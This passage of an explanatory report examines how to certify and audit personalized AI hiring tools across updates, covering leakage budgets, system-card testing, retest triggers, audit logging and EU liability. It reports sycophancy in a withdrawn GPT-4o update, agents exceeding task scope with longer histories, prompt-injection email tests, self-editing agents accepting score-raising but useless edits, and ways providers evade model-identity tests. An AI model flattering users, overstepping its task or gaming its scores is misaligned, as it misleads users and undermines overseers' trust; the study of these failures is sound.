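Each certificate permits some leakage, and these amounts add up. If every update may leak 5%, three updates could change up to 15% of the decisions outside all their scopes. After 20 updates, which the hiring vendor would reach in less than seven years, the combined limit is 100% and guarantees nothing. This resembles the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues studied in medical software, except that the total here measures changed decisions, which are not necessarily less accurate.

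The declared scopes add up too. Ten updates, each with a declared scope covering a different 9% of traffic, would together cover 90%, leaving only 10% of decisions protected. A certifier should therefore limit the combined scope as well as the leakage.

Comparing the newest model directly with the audited version gives a tighter limit on the total change than adding up the limits for each update. Usama and Qadir applied four successive anchored updates to Qwen. The limits for each update added up to 12.0%, while comparing the first and last models directly gave a certified limit of 5.2%. The measured change was 4.3%. Four ordinary updates changed 19.0% of the decisions outside all four scopes on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama.

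The chance of issuing a wrong certificate also accumulates. One solution is to share a total error of 5% among all future updates, giving update number t a share of

5% × 6 / (π² × t²)

The first update gets an error budget of 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many updates follow. This requires only modest extra testing. In a fixed test with no leaks, the first update would need 69 inputs and the fifteenth 174. Balachandran budgets errors in a similar way for tests of accuracy. The vendor should test each update on fresh traffic, because if it uses a test result to choose which model to keep, the next model partly depends on that test data.

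All of this assumes that the traffic stays much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also identifies this assumption as a weakness of the error budget for medical updates. If some kinds of application become up to three times as common as in the test, the share of all decisions affected by leaks could triple. In Balachandran's simulations of sudden changes, a nominal 95% range for the running average missed the true value in 15.9% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced the misses to 6.5%, close to the intended 5%.

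### Thousands of variants, and memory

Each update that Usama and Qadir tested replaced a single model with another. They did not test a service that updates hundreds of customers' adapters at once.

The vendor could keep the chance of any wrong certificate across 1,200 updates below 5% by allowing each update 1/1,200 of that error. If it found no leaks, a fixed test would then need 197 inputs per update instead of 59. That increase would be manageable, but finding the inputs is harder, since an employer with 60 applicants a year sees only about 20 per release. The vendor could use stored or synthetic applications, but the certificate would then apply only to applications like those.

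Requiring a release to pass at every employer before any of them could receive it would be impractical. Even if a harmless release had a 99% chance of passing at each employer, and the results were independent, it would have only a 2% chance of passing at all 400. The vendor could instead keep the old version only for the employers where the new one failed, if the old base model was still available.

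A new employer's first adapter may leave no out-of-scope traffic to test, because the vendor trains it to change how the tool ranks that employer's applicants. The vendor would have to declare a narrower scope, such as warehouse jobs only, or test the adapter for accuracy and bias instead.

An assessor could also combine sampling with leakage tests by picking adapters at random, testing each one for leakage, and estimating how many of the rest leak too much. If each leakage test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad adapter, the sample needed from a large population grows only from 59 to 62 adapters. These numbers come from the formulas, and nobody appears to have tried the combined method on real customers' adapters.

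There is less evidence about adaptations made of text. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) used a betting test on small AI agents that kept rewriting their own system prompts. When no real improvement was available, agents that kept every edit that raised their test score accepted 13 to 21 useless edits per run, while agents using the betting test accepted almost none. The 5% error limit applies to each edit, so 400 agents that each tested one useless edit could be expected to accept up to 20 in total. The method also requires scoring the old and new prompts on the same inputs. *PACE* used questions with known answers, but judgments of which response is better would also work and are easier to get for a recruiter's conversations.

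The definition of leakage doesn't require the weights to change, so a tester could compare the same model with memory off and on. If the declared scope were the style of the answers, any changed ranking would count as leakage. The tester would have to sample users as well as questions, because asking a thousand questions with one recruiter's notes in memory would reveal little about the effect of another's. Even then, the result would be valid only until the notes changed.

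## What AI companies test, and when they test again

A hiring vendor often buys its base model from a large AI company, which has already tested the model and published the results in a system card. A certifier who wants to reuse those results has to know which version was tested and what would make the company test again.

### Which version the system cards describe

Developers save many snapshots of a model during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports tests of the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. The two products have identical weights, so a hash of the weights cannot distinguish them, but their safeguards differ and they can answer the same request differently. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has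 looser safeguards, and only vetted customers can use it directly. Anthropic tested Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what ordinary users get, and it labels the results accordingly.

Some results come from versions of the model that are neither product. To test whether the model would run online influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant without safeguards. It also gave outside testers iterations of the model with and without training against harmful behavior.

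The safety instructions in Anthropic's system prompt for claude.ai also improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A hiring vendor that builds on Claude and writes its own system prompt can't assume it will get the same improvement.

The card is more than 200 pages long, but its table of contents lists no section on memory, custom instructions or models that customers have fine-tuned. Anthropic has since released a newer pair, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two sets of safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the new card's opening section and earlier versions, so Anthropic probably still tests final snapshots by default.

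OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that many safety tests were run without the safeguards that surround the model in the company's products. The deception tests also left out the standard developer prompt that all of OpenAI's own products include. This is a good way to find faults in the weights, because a filter can't hide them, but many of the figures therefore describe a configuration that no ChatGPT user gets.

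OpenAI measured the effect of added text in one set of tests. It placed models in simulated workplaces and counted unintended outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorized purchases. It then repeated the tests after adding a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting.

| Model | Measure | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the earlier model) | Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% |
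| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Any unintended outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorized transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The same kind of instruction more than halved the overall rate for Sol, the older model, but barely changed it for Astra, the newer one. A vendor that had measured its system prompt's effect on Sol would have to measure it again on Astra.

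OpenAI did test some differences between users. It ran its tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections in place. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, and ran some tests with "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. Because OpenAI designed these adaptations to make the model safer, the results are poor evidence about what happens when the model remembers a recruiter's opinions.

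The cards also change after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly. In June, Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it, including the description of one safeguard. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. The figures for Sol in the Astra card may therefore come from a later version of Sol than those in Sol's own card. A certifier who relies on a system card should record its date and keep a copy.

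### Testing the same weights in a new product

In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card for "dots", agents that run continuously. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and can follow up on tasks by email, text message or Slack. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, so a rule that required new tests only for new weights would not have covered them. OpenAI tested them anyway, because working for long periods without supervision could change how the model behaves.

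Many results were similar to those for Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In one test, each of 100 simulated runs contained 500 emails, of which 166 were written to trick the agent into doing something harmful. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, OpenAI changed the agent's permissions or the scope of its task partway through, and the agent responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases.

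The agent went beyond its task more often as its history grew longer. OpenAI gave it an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, often changing what it was allowed to do without announcing the change. OpenAI flagged samples in which the agent went moderately beyond the task, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. These made up 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% of samples with ten. None of the violations was severe.

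Memory poses a similar problem for a certifier. A tester who starts every test with a fresh copy of the agent would miss most of this effect, but an employer's recruiters would use an agent that had already done dozens of tasks for them. The hiring vendor could copy OpenAI's method by testing its assistant after 5, 10 and 50 earlier tasks and checking whether details about one vacancy affect its work on the next.

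### What makes a company test again

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company follows California's law on frontier models and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each model covered by the Code, the developer writes a model report explaining why it considers the systemic risks acceptable.

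OpenAI commits to updating the report, after a new risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined. It gives three examples:

- Further training materially changes the model's capabilities.
- The model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's own systems, materially increases the risk.
- A serious incident occurs.

OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

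OpenAI's older, separate safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls for measuring certain dangerous capabilities "during each covered deployment". Because OpenAI now releases models more often, it relies on tests it can repeat quickly and checks them with occasional deeper studies. OpenAI was rewriting this policy in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

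Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk. The company publishes periodic risk reports, and the system card for each new model describes how that model changes the analysis in the latest report. New information can also change a rating. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

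These policies are about extreme harm. OpenAI's governance framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its examples of severe harm start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from a hiring adapter that halves women's chances of selection falls far below both thresholds. The model developer might never retest after a problem like this, so a certifier can't rely on it to do so.

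### Whether many small adaptations can trigger a new test

Small changes to the shared model can add up to a trigger, because OpenAI's six-month check compares the model with its state at the last report update. Suppose OpenAI treated a rise of 10 points on a capability test as material, and each monthly update added 3 points. No single update would reach the threshold, but the fourth would bring the total to 12 points. This is like comparing each new version of a medical device with the original as well as the previous version.

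Differences between customers' copies don't add up in the same way. If 400 adapters each raised their own copy's score by three points, no copy would have changed by more than three points. The main concern is a single adapter that changes its copy a lot, but no published trigger depends on how many variants exist or how much the most unusual one differs from the base model.

The other triggers for retesting help only a little. OpenAI could treat a new memory feature as an integration that increases risk, but it would then reassess the feature once for everyone. Connecting the model to an employer's own software does not clearly count as an integration into "OpenAI's systems". A serious incident involving a single customer's variant could trigger a reassessment, but only after the harm has happened.

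The hiring vendor would therefore need its own triggers for a new assessment. It could order one when more than 2% of adapters fail their tests at one release, when any adapter changes more than a fifth of the base model's shortlisting decisions, or when the number of employers has doubled since the last sample. The exact numbers are debatable, but all three triggers respond to variation across users.

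### What fine-tuning services check

A company that trains adapters for its customers can also test each one as soon as training ends. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for its fine-tuning service described two automatic checks. The first screened the customer's training data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, and stopped training if it found too much. The second simulated conversations with the finished model, and Microsoft blocked the model if it produced harmful content too often.

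Microsoft told the customer which categories of harm had caused a failure. After checking the finished model, its service logged only whether the customer could deploy it. An auditor reading the log later could not tell whether the model had barely passed or passed easily.

Checks like these test individual variants, which the system cards and risk reports generally don't. But the checks are designed to catch a model that has become abusive or dangerous. A hiring adapter could rank women lower in polite language and pass both. At the same point, after training and before release, the vendor could also run each adapter on its fixed set of test applications and store the full scores for an auditor.

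### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A model can pass a company's tests and still have a serious behavioral fault. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests but made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

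OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. At the time, it reviewed each candidate in several ways:

- It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests, which could block a release, looked mostly at harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide.
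- A small share of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It released the model on the basis of the favorable test results, despite the testers' unease.

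It finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. This probably encouraged the model to agree with users, since people sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A certifier should therefore test a new base model, adapter, prompt and memory system together, even if each has passed alone.

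OpenAI wrote that it had seen the model's memory of a user worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. Later experiments with other memory systems found large increases in some models and none in others, so the statement looks reasonable for its time but too weak to rely on now. OpenAI didn't publish figures comparing the withdrawn model with memory on and off.

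Afterward, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that with 500 million weekly users, a single default can't capture every preference.

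The emergency prompt change on Sunday night was itself an adaptation that affected a huge number of people. Requiring a full assessment first would have left the sycophantic version running for longer. A certificate should therefore allow urgent repairs if the vendor can reverse them and tests them within a fixed number of days.

### Testing the shared model or personalized versions too

Companies have good reasons to concentrate on testing the shared model. A fault in it reaches every user, and repairing it once repairs it for all of them. The knowledge someone needs to make a weapon is mostly in the weights, so notes about a user's job or food preferences are unlikely to add much. No company could test every user's version of a chatbot before release, and reading the memories a chatbot has stored about real users in order to test it would invade their privacy.

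The companies rely on monitoring to catch what these tests miss. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a layered approach that combines training, isolated test environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring after release. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever a customer's request involves tools. Constantin estimates that its new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI argues that measures such as monitoring may work better against harmful manipulation than testing the model in advance.

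The GPT-4o case supports this approach more than its critics might expect, because the fault was in the shared model and a simple sycophancy test with memory off would probably have caught it. Monitoring caught it within about two days.

But that fault affected everyone, so it was unusually easy to notice. A monitor that looks for dangerous actions would miss 20 employers' adapters that favor men, because no single ranking looks wrong and a model company doesn't normally know applicants' sex. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may let it do more, so a certifier shouldn't assume that the results cover every variant.

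A company could afford to test some personalized versions of a model. It could write 59 varied user profiles and run 500 questions about advice, fairness and factual accuracy with each profile, then once more with no profile, for a total of 30,000 answers. Before launching Astra, OpenAI simulated the model's behavior on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, many of which would take far more computing than a chat answer. If all 59 profiles passed, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar profiles would fail. Invented profiles may differ from real ones, so the company could add profiles from employees who agreed to take part.

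It makes the most sense for the model company to test the shared weights for severe dangers and a panel of profiles for common behavioral faults. The hiring vendor would test every adapter on hiring. Until model companies publish results from such a panel, a certifier should treat a system card as evidence about the base model only.

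## Keeping audit evidence tied to the version that ran

An audit tests a model on a particular day, but people may rely on the results months later. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich measured how well audit results hold up over time. The study has language models act as venture capitalists. Each model reads a short startup pitch, decides whether to invest, and names an amount in euros. Only the founder's name and university vary between versions of the same pitch, so any difference in funding comes from those details or from chance.

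### Three audits of simulated investors

The audit used 36 founder names, chosen to suggest different genders and origins, and paired each name with six universities. Three were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per pitch. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using one pitch in each of the first two rounds and six in the third. In total, the audit made 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and, from 2026, Anthropic.

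Three of the four models audited in 2025 became unavailable within nine months. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI stopped offering DeepSeek-V3.1 through the access route used in the audit.

The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name but behaved differently. In 2025, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later, the gap was €12,966. In 2025, it also gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names, but this advantage had disappeared a year later.

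The evidence for a change is good but not overwhelming. Together, the nine effects that Facchini measured shifted more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), though no single effect passed the strictest test. When GPT-4.1 repeated the task five weeks later, the elite advantage had barely moved, so short-term variation probably doesn't explain its decline over the year. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, but the 2025 software didn't record which model answered each call, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI changed the model or only the way it ran.

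### A shared bias and evidence about one model

All the models favored elite universities on the original pitch in every round. In the third round, the bias was clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that the bias is common to a whole family of models trained on similar data, probably because the data reflect investors' past preferences. An audit result is evidence about one model on one date, so it can go out of date while the bias persists.

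Facchini worked out this theory after seeing the first two rounds, so those results are consistent with it but don't test it independently. Facchini says an auditor would want to measure the preference for elite graduates, but doesn't claim that it is unfair.

One of Facchini's proposals is to audit a property across a provider's successive models. The hiring vendor could learn from this which biases to expect in its next base model, but not whether that model will pass. If six successive models had impact ratios for women between 0.78 and 0.95, all six would favor men, but only some would meet a minimum of 0.8. The audit also wouldn't detect a bias that comes from one employer's adapter.

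The bias can also change form in the next model. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor about 33 points more often. But among the founders who got money, the gap in how much they got fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have recorded an improvement. An auditor of the hiring tool should likewise check both who makes the shortlist and how the shortlisted applicants score.

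### How much notice providers give

Facchini also read the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. The table compares the notice they promise before retiring a generally available model with the notice they gave in the study.

| Provider or host | Promised notice | Notice given for an audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
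| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice specified in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for shortening it here. None of the contracts promised a stable model, and the providers can edit the documentation that contains the notice periods. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

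A provider can also change which model a name refers to. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, which a customer who looks only at the model's answers wouldn't see. Anthropic promises not to change the model behind a fixed name, but the promise doesn't cover safety filters, default settings or infrastructure, so these can still change.

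### Yearly audits and audits triggered by changes

New York City's bias audits of hiring tools expire after a year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, doesn't require a new audit if the model changes before then. If Facchini's four original models had powered hiring tools audited on the same day in September 2025, three would have become unavailable before their audits expired.

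The data can be out of date from the start, because the audit normally has to use past decisions. Suppose an auditor examines the 400-employer tool on 1 January, using the previous year's decisions by three base models. The vendor releases a fourth model the next day. Employers can rely on the audit for the rest of the year, although it includes no decisions by the fourth model or the two released after it. Employers must publish a summary that includes the date of the audit and the date they began using the tool, but the rule doesn't require them to state the model's version.

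The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the law requires no specific action when an audit finds a disparity, though employers must still obey anti-discrimination law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 found enforcement of the law "ineffective".

Facchini would instead require a new audit after events such as a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the model's fingerprint (a code that identifies the configuration behind a response). This rule is better for announced changes, but a fixed deadline works even when the provider announces nothing. The hiring vendor should use both, testing again after each known change and at least once a year. Memory changes too often for each edit to trigger an audit, so the vendor would have to test samples of it.

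### Reconstructing one rejection

Facchini also proposes that every response should identify the model that produced it. That would have helped with GPT-4.1, but a name isn't always enough. Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite founders about €37,000 more than others in September 2026, and this gap grew by about €34,000 in five weeks, although the model name returned with each response stayed the same. (Facchini repeated the test only once, so this may be ordinary variation between runs.)

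For a personalized model, the record has to include everything that could differ between users. Suppose a woman applies to one of the 400 employers on 3 March. The tool gives her 61 points, the cut-off is 65, and the employer rejects her. She complains on 3 November, after the vendor has replaced the base model and the adapter twice. To reconstruct the variant that scored her, the vendor would need a record like this:

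| Part | What to store | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Requested version, version named in the response, and a hash if the vendor has the weights | The January release |
| Adapter | Hash and a saved copy | The employer's adapter for that release |
| System prompt | Full text | Version 14, which asks for a score out of 100 |
| Memory | The exact notes the model received | "Prefers candidates without career breaks" |
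| Retrieved documents | The passages and file versions used | The job description of 20 February |
| Safety filters | Version, settings and any effect on the text | A filter removed her date of birth |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the output is), random seed and any other settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 4121 |
| Decision | Application, score, cut-off and what the recruiter did | 61 points, and the recruiter never opened the application |

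An investigator can now rerun her application, but one run would prove little because the scores are partly random. Suppose it reaches 65 points in 22 of 200 runs with the note about career breaks and in 164 of 200 without it. The note probably kept her off the shortlist. If the vendor hadn't saved the note, the investigator would have had only the runs without it and might have blamed her rejection on bad luck.

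This works only if the base model still exists. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and a customer can't save a copy of a closed model. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for as long as the company exists, but an investigator would still need access to them.

The vendor could reduce this dependence by scoring every applicant twice at the time, with and without memory, and saving both results. If each employer had 60 applicants a year, this would add 24,000 scores. At 50 kilobytes per record, a year's full records would take 1.2 gigabytes, which is too little to justify discarding them.

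### What statistical tests show about a model's identity

An auditor may not want to take the vendor's word for which model is running. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a check that needs only the model's answers:

1. The auditor collects several answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service.
2. A program measures how much the answers differ, position by position.
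3. If answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from the same source do, beyond what chance would explain, the service is probably running something else.

Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. When they checked 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had published.

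*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test, which uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next tokens. The tester repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and compares the average probabilities before and after a suspected change. In the laboratory, the test could detect one step of full fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

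Adapters were much harder to detect. In one small model, the first training step moved the weights about 3,000 times as much with full fine-tuning as with an adapter. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it requires the service to reveal its probabilities, which only 23% of the services reachable through one large gateway did. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

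These tests work best when the provider isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider can weaken them by substituting another model for only a random share of requests. The provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send those to the right model. *DiFR* (2025) notes that tests like Gao's compare only the overall distribution of answers. A shared random seed could allow a more exact comparison.

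Evidence that a model's weights are unchanged doesn't establish that two users get the same behavior. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines change detection as deciding whether a model's parameters are the same at two times. Under that definition, two recruiters have the same model if the weights are identical, even if the notes in memory are opposite. An audit run from a new account doesn't include either recruiter's notes, so it can pass without detecting their effect.

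Testing from a recruiter's own account can produce the opposite error. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) compared the answers nine models gave after long conversations to the answers they gave in new ones. A standard equality test wrongly judged each model to be different from itself in 55% to 100% of trials. Tian studied conversation history rather than stored memory, but both reach the model as text. The auditor can avoid this error by giving the trusted copy the same history, but only if someone has saved it.

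### What hardware attestation can prove

Hardware can provide stronger evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, including the operating system. The hardware calculates a hash of the code and data loaded there. In remote attestation, the processor uses a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer to sign a report containing this hash, and an auditor elsewhere checks the signature.

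*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to AI tests. The auditor runs the tests inside the protected environment and gets signed evidence that links the results to the model. The operator of a self-driving car could then prove in court that the model driving at the time of an accident was the audited one. The prototype was slow and needed a compressed model. With suitable graphics processors, running the model might still cost about five times as much, which would be affordable for 24,000 job applications a year but not for a popular chatbot.

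An auditor still has to trust the hardware maker. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that attestation proves which model version ran only if the measurement includes the model file, and that not all systems include it today. The hiring vendor would have to include each employer's adapter in the measurement too.

Measuring the weights and software when the tool starts wouldn't distinguish two recruiters, because their notes arrive later, with each request. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), hardware signatures are evidence of what ran if the auditor also has detailed logs of all the software and data. The vendor could therefore hash the complete input for each application, including the notes, and have the hardware sign the hash with the score. This would prove that the career-break note was part of the input,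 but the investigator would still need the reruns to test whether the note lowered the score.

### Logging and monitoring under the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* adds that the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or a substantial modification, and to monitoring the system after sale. The article's text doesn't mention adapters, prompts or memory. But a vendor can hardly identify a substantial modification from logs that omit the adapter, so the logs should include its hash. Memory is worth logging because a recruiter's notes can create a risk without changing anything else in the log.

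*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logging inputs, outputs and model versions isn't enough, because many serious failures come from how people and the system work together. In the rejected applicant's case, the employer may have told the vendor that a recruiter reviews every score, but only a log of the recruiter's actions would show that nobody opened her application.

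Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance document from the company BAUER GROUP. Her complaint came after eight months, so an employer that kept them for only six might have nothing left to show her. The vendor's contract should require employers to keep the records for as long as an applicant can bring a claim, especially since a court may order their disclosure.

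Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. The definition of this monitoring quoted by aai-institute covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems. The hiring vendor should therefore track complaints and results separately for each employer, because a few bad adapters could go unnoticed in a total for all 400.

The vendor has this duty even when another company controls the base model. But Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for changes to a general-purpose model inside a high-risk system. The vendor could ask for one in the written agreement that Article 25 requires it to make with the model's developer.

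### Keeping memory as evidence or deleting it for privacy

A complete record conflicts with privacy because a recruiter's notes may contain personal opinions and details about other applicants. If the recruiter deletes the career-break note in April, the best explanation for the March rejection disappears too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs it. It makes exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. These exceptions could justify keeping the notes behind a particular decision, but not a copy of every conversation in case someone complains.

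The vendor could delete the notes and keep only a hash for checking any copy that turned up later. But nobody could then recover the text and rerun the application, unless the note was short enough to guess. Replacing other people's names with codes protects those people better, but it can change the score if the model reacted to a name.

A better compromise is to keep the evidence separate from the memory the tool uses. When the recruiter deletes a note, the tool stops using it immediately. If the note was part of the input for a decision, an encrypted copy stays in that applicant's file until the deadline for claims passes. The vendor can't use the copy for training, and staff can open it only to investigate a complaint. After the deadline, the vendor deletes the text and keeps only the scores with and without memory, which contain much less personal information.

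Keeping memory out of the ranking step, as suggested earlier, would also avoid most of this conflict, because the record would only have to show that the model received no notes. Recruiters would lose some personalization, but they could put any legitimate preference in the job description, where the employer can review it and the vendor can save it.

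## Who is liable when a personalized version causes harm

In the EU, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends this no-fault liability to all software. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies first supply in the EU on or after 9 December 2026.

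The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covered products supplied "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive was to continue only for products supplied before that date, so neither covered products supplied on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing 9 December to 8 December.

### Which products and harms the directive covers

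Software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

Chatbots are harder to classify because information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice decided under the old directive that a newspaper's health tip was not a defective product, although it told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's developer could argue that bad advice is also just information, but the chatbot is software, and the fault may lie in a design that led it to give that advice to that user. The new directive doesn't settle which argument is right.

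People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use the property only for work, and for the loss of data they don't use for work. Companies can't claim.

Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss don't by themselves trigger liability under this directive. The applicant whom the hiring tool rejected because of a note about career breaks therefore couldn't use it to claim for the lost job, and would have to rely on discrimination law, normally against the employer. Similarly, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

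The directive matters more for the dosing program described earlier, which adapts to each Parkinson's patient.

### When a personalized version is defective

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how any ability to keep learning affects the product. According to the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. The company behind the dosing program therefore can't excuse a dangerous dose by saying the program learned it from the patient.

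Whether a program is defective depends on what the public at large can expect, not on what one patient expects. Two patients' programs can recommend different doses, but both patients are entitled to a safe dose. A warning that "results vary between users" doesn't make an unsafe program safe. But a patient can't prove that a program is defective just by showing that the company later released a better one.

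When deciding liability, courts consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with an AI product. For example, if a dosing program takes readings from another company's wristband, the program's maker should expect that company to update the wristband.

### Why the manufacturer stays liable after the sale

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product into circulation. The new directive keeps this defense but removes it when the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, such as:

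- software, including updates
- a connected digital service that the product needs
- the lack of an update needed for safety
- a substantial modification.

A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, or if it authorizes or consents to someone else's modification. The maker of a cloud-based AI product therefore usually keeps control for as long as the product runs and loses the defense for defects in the software.

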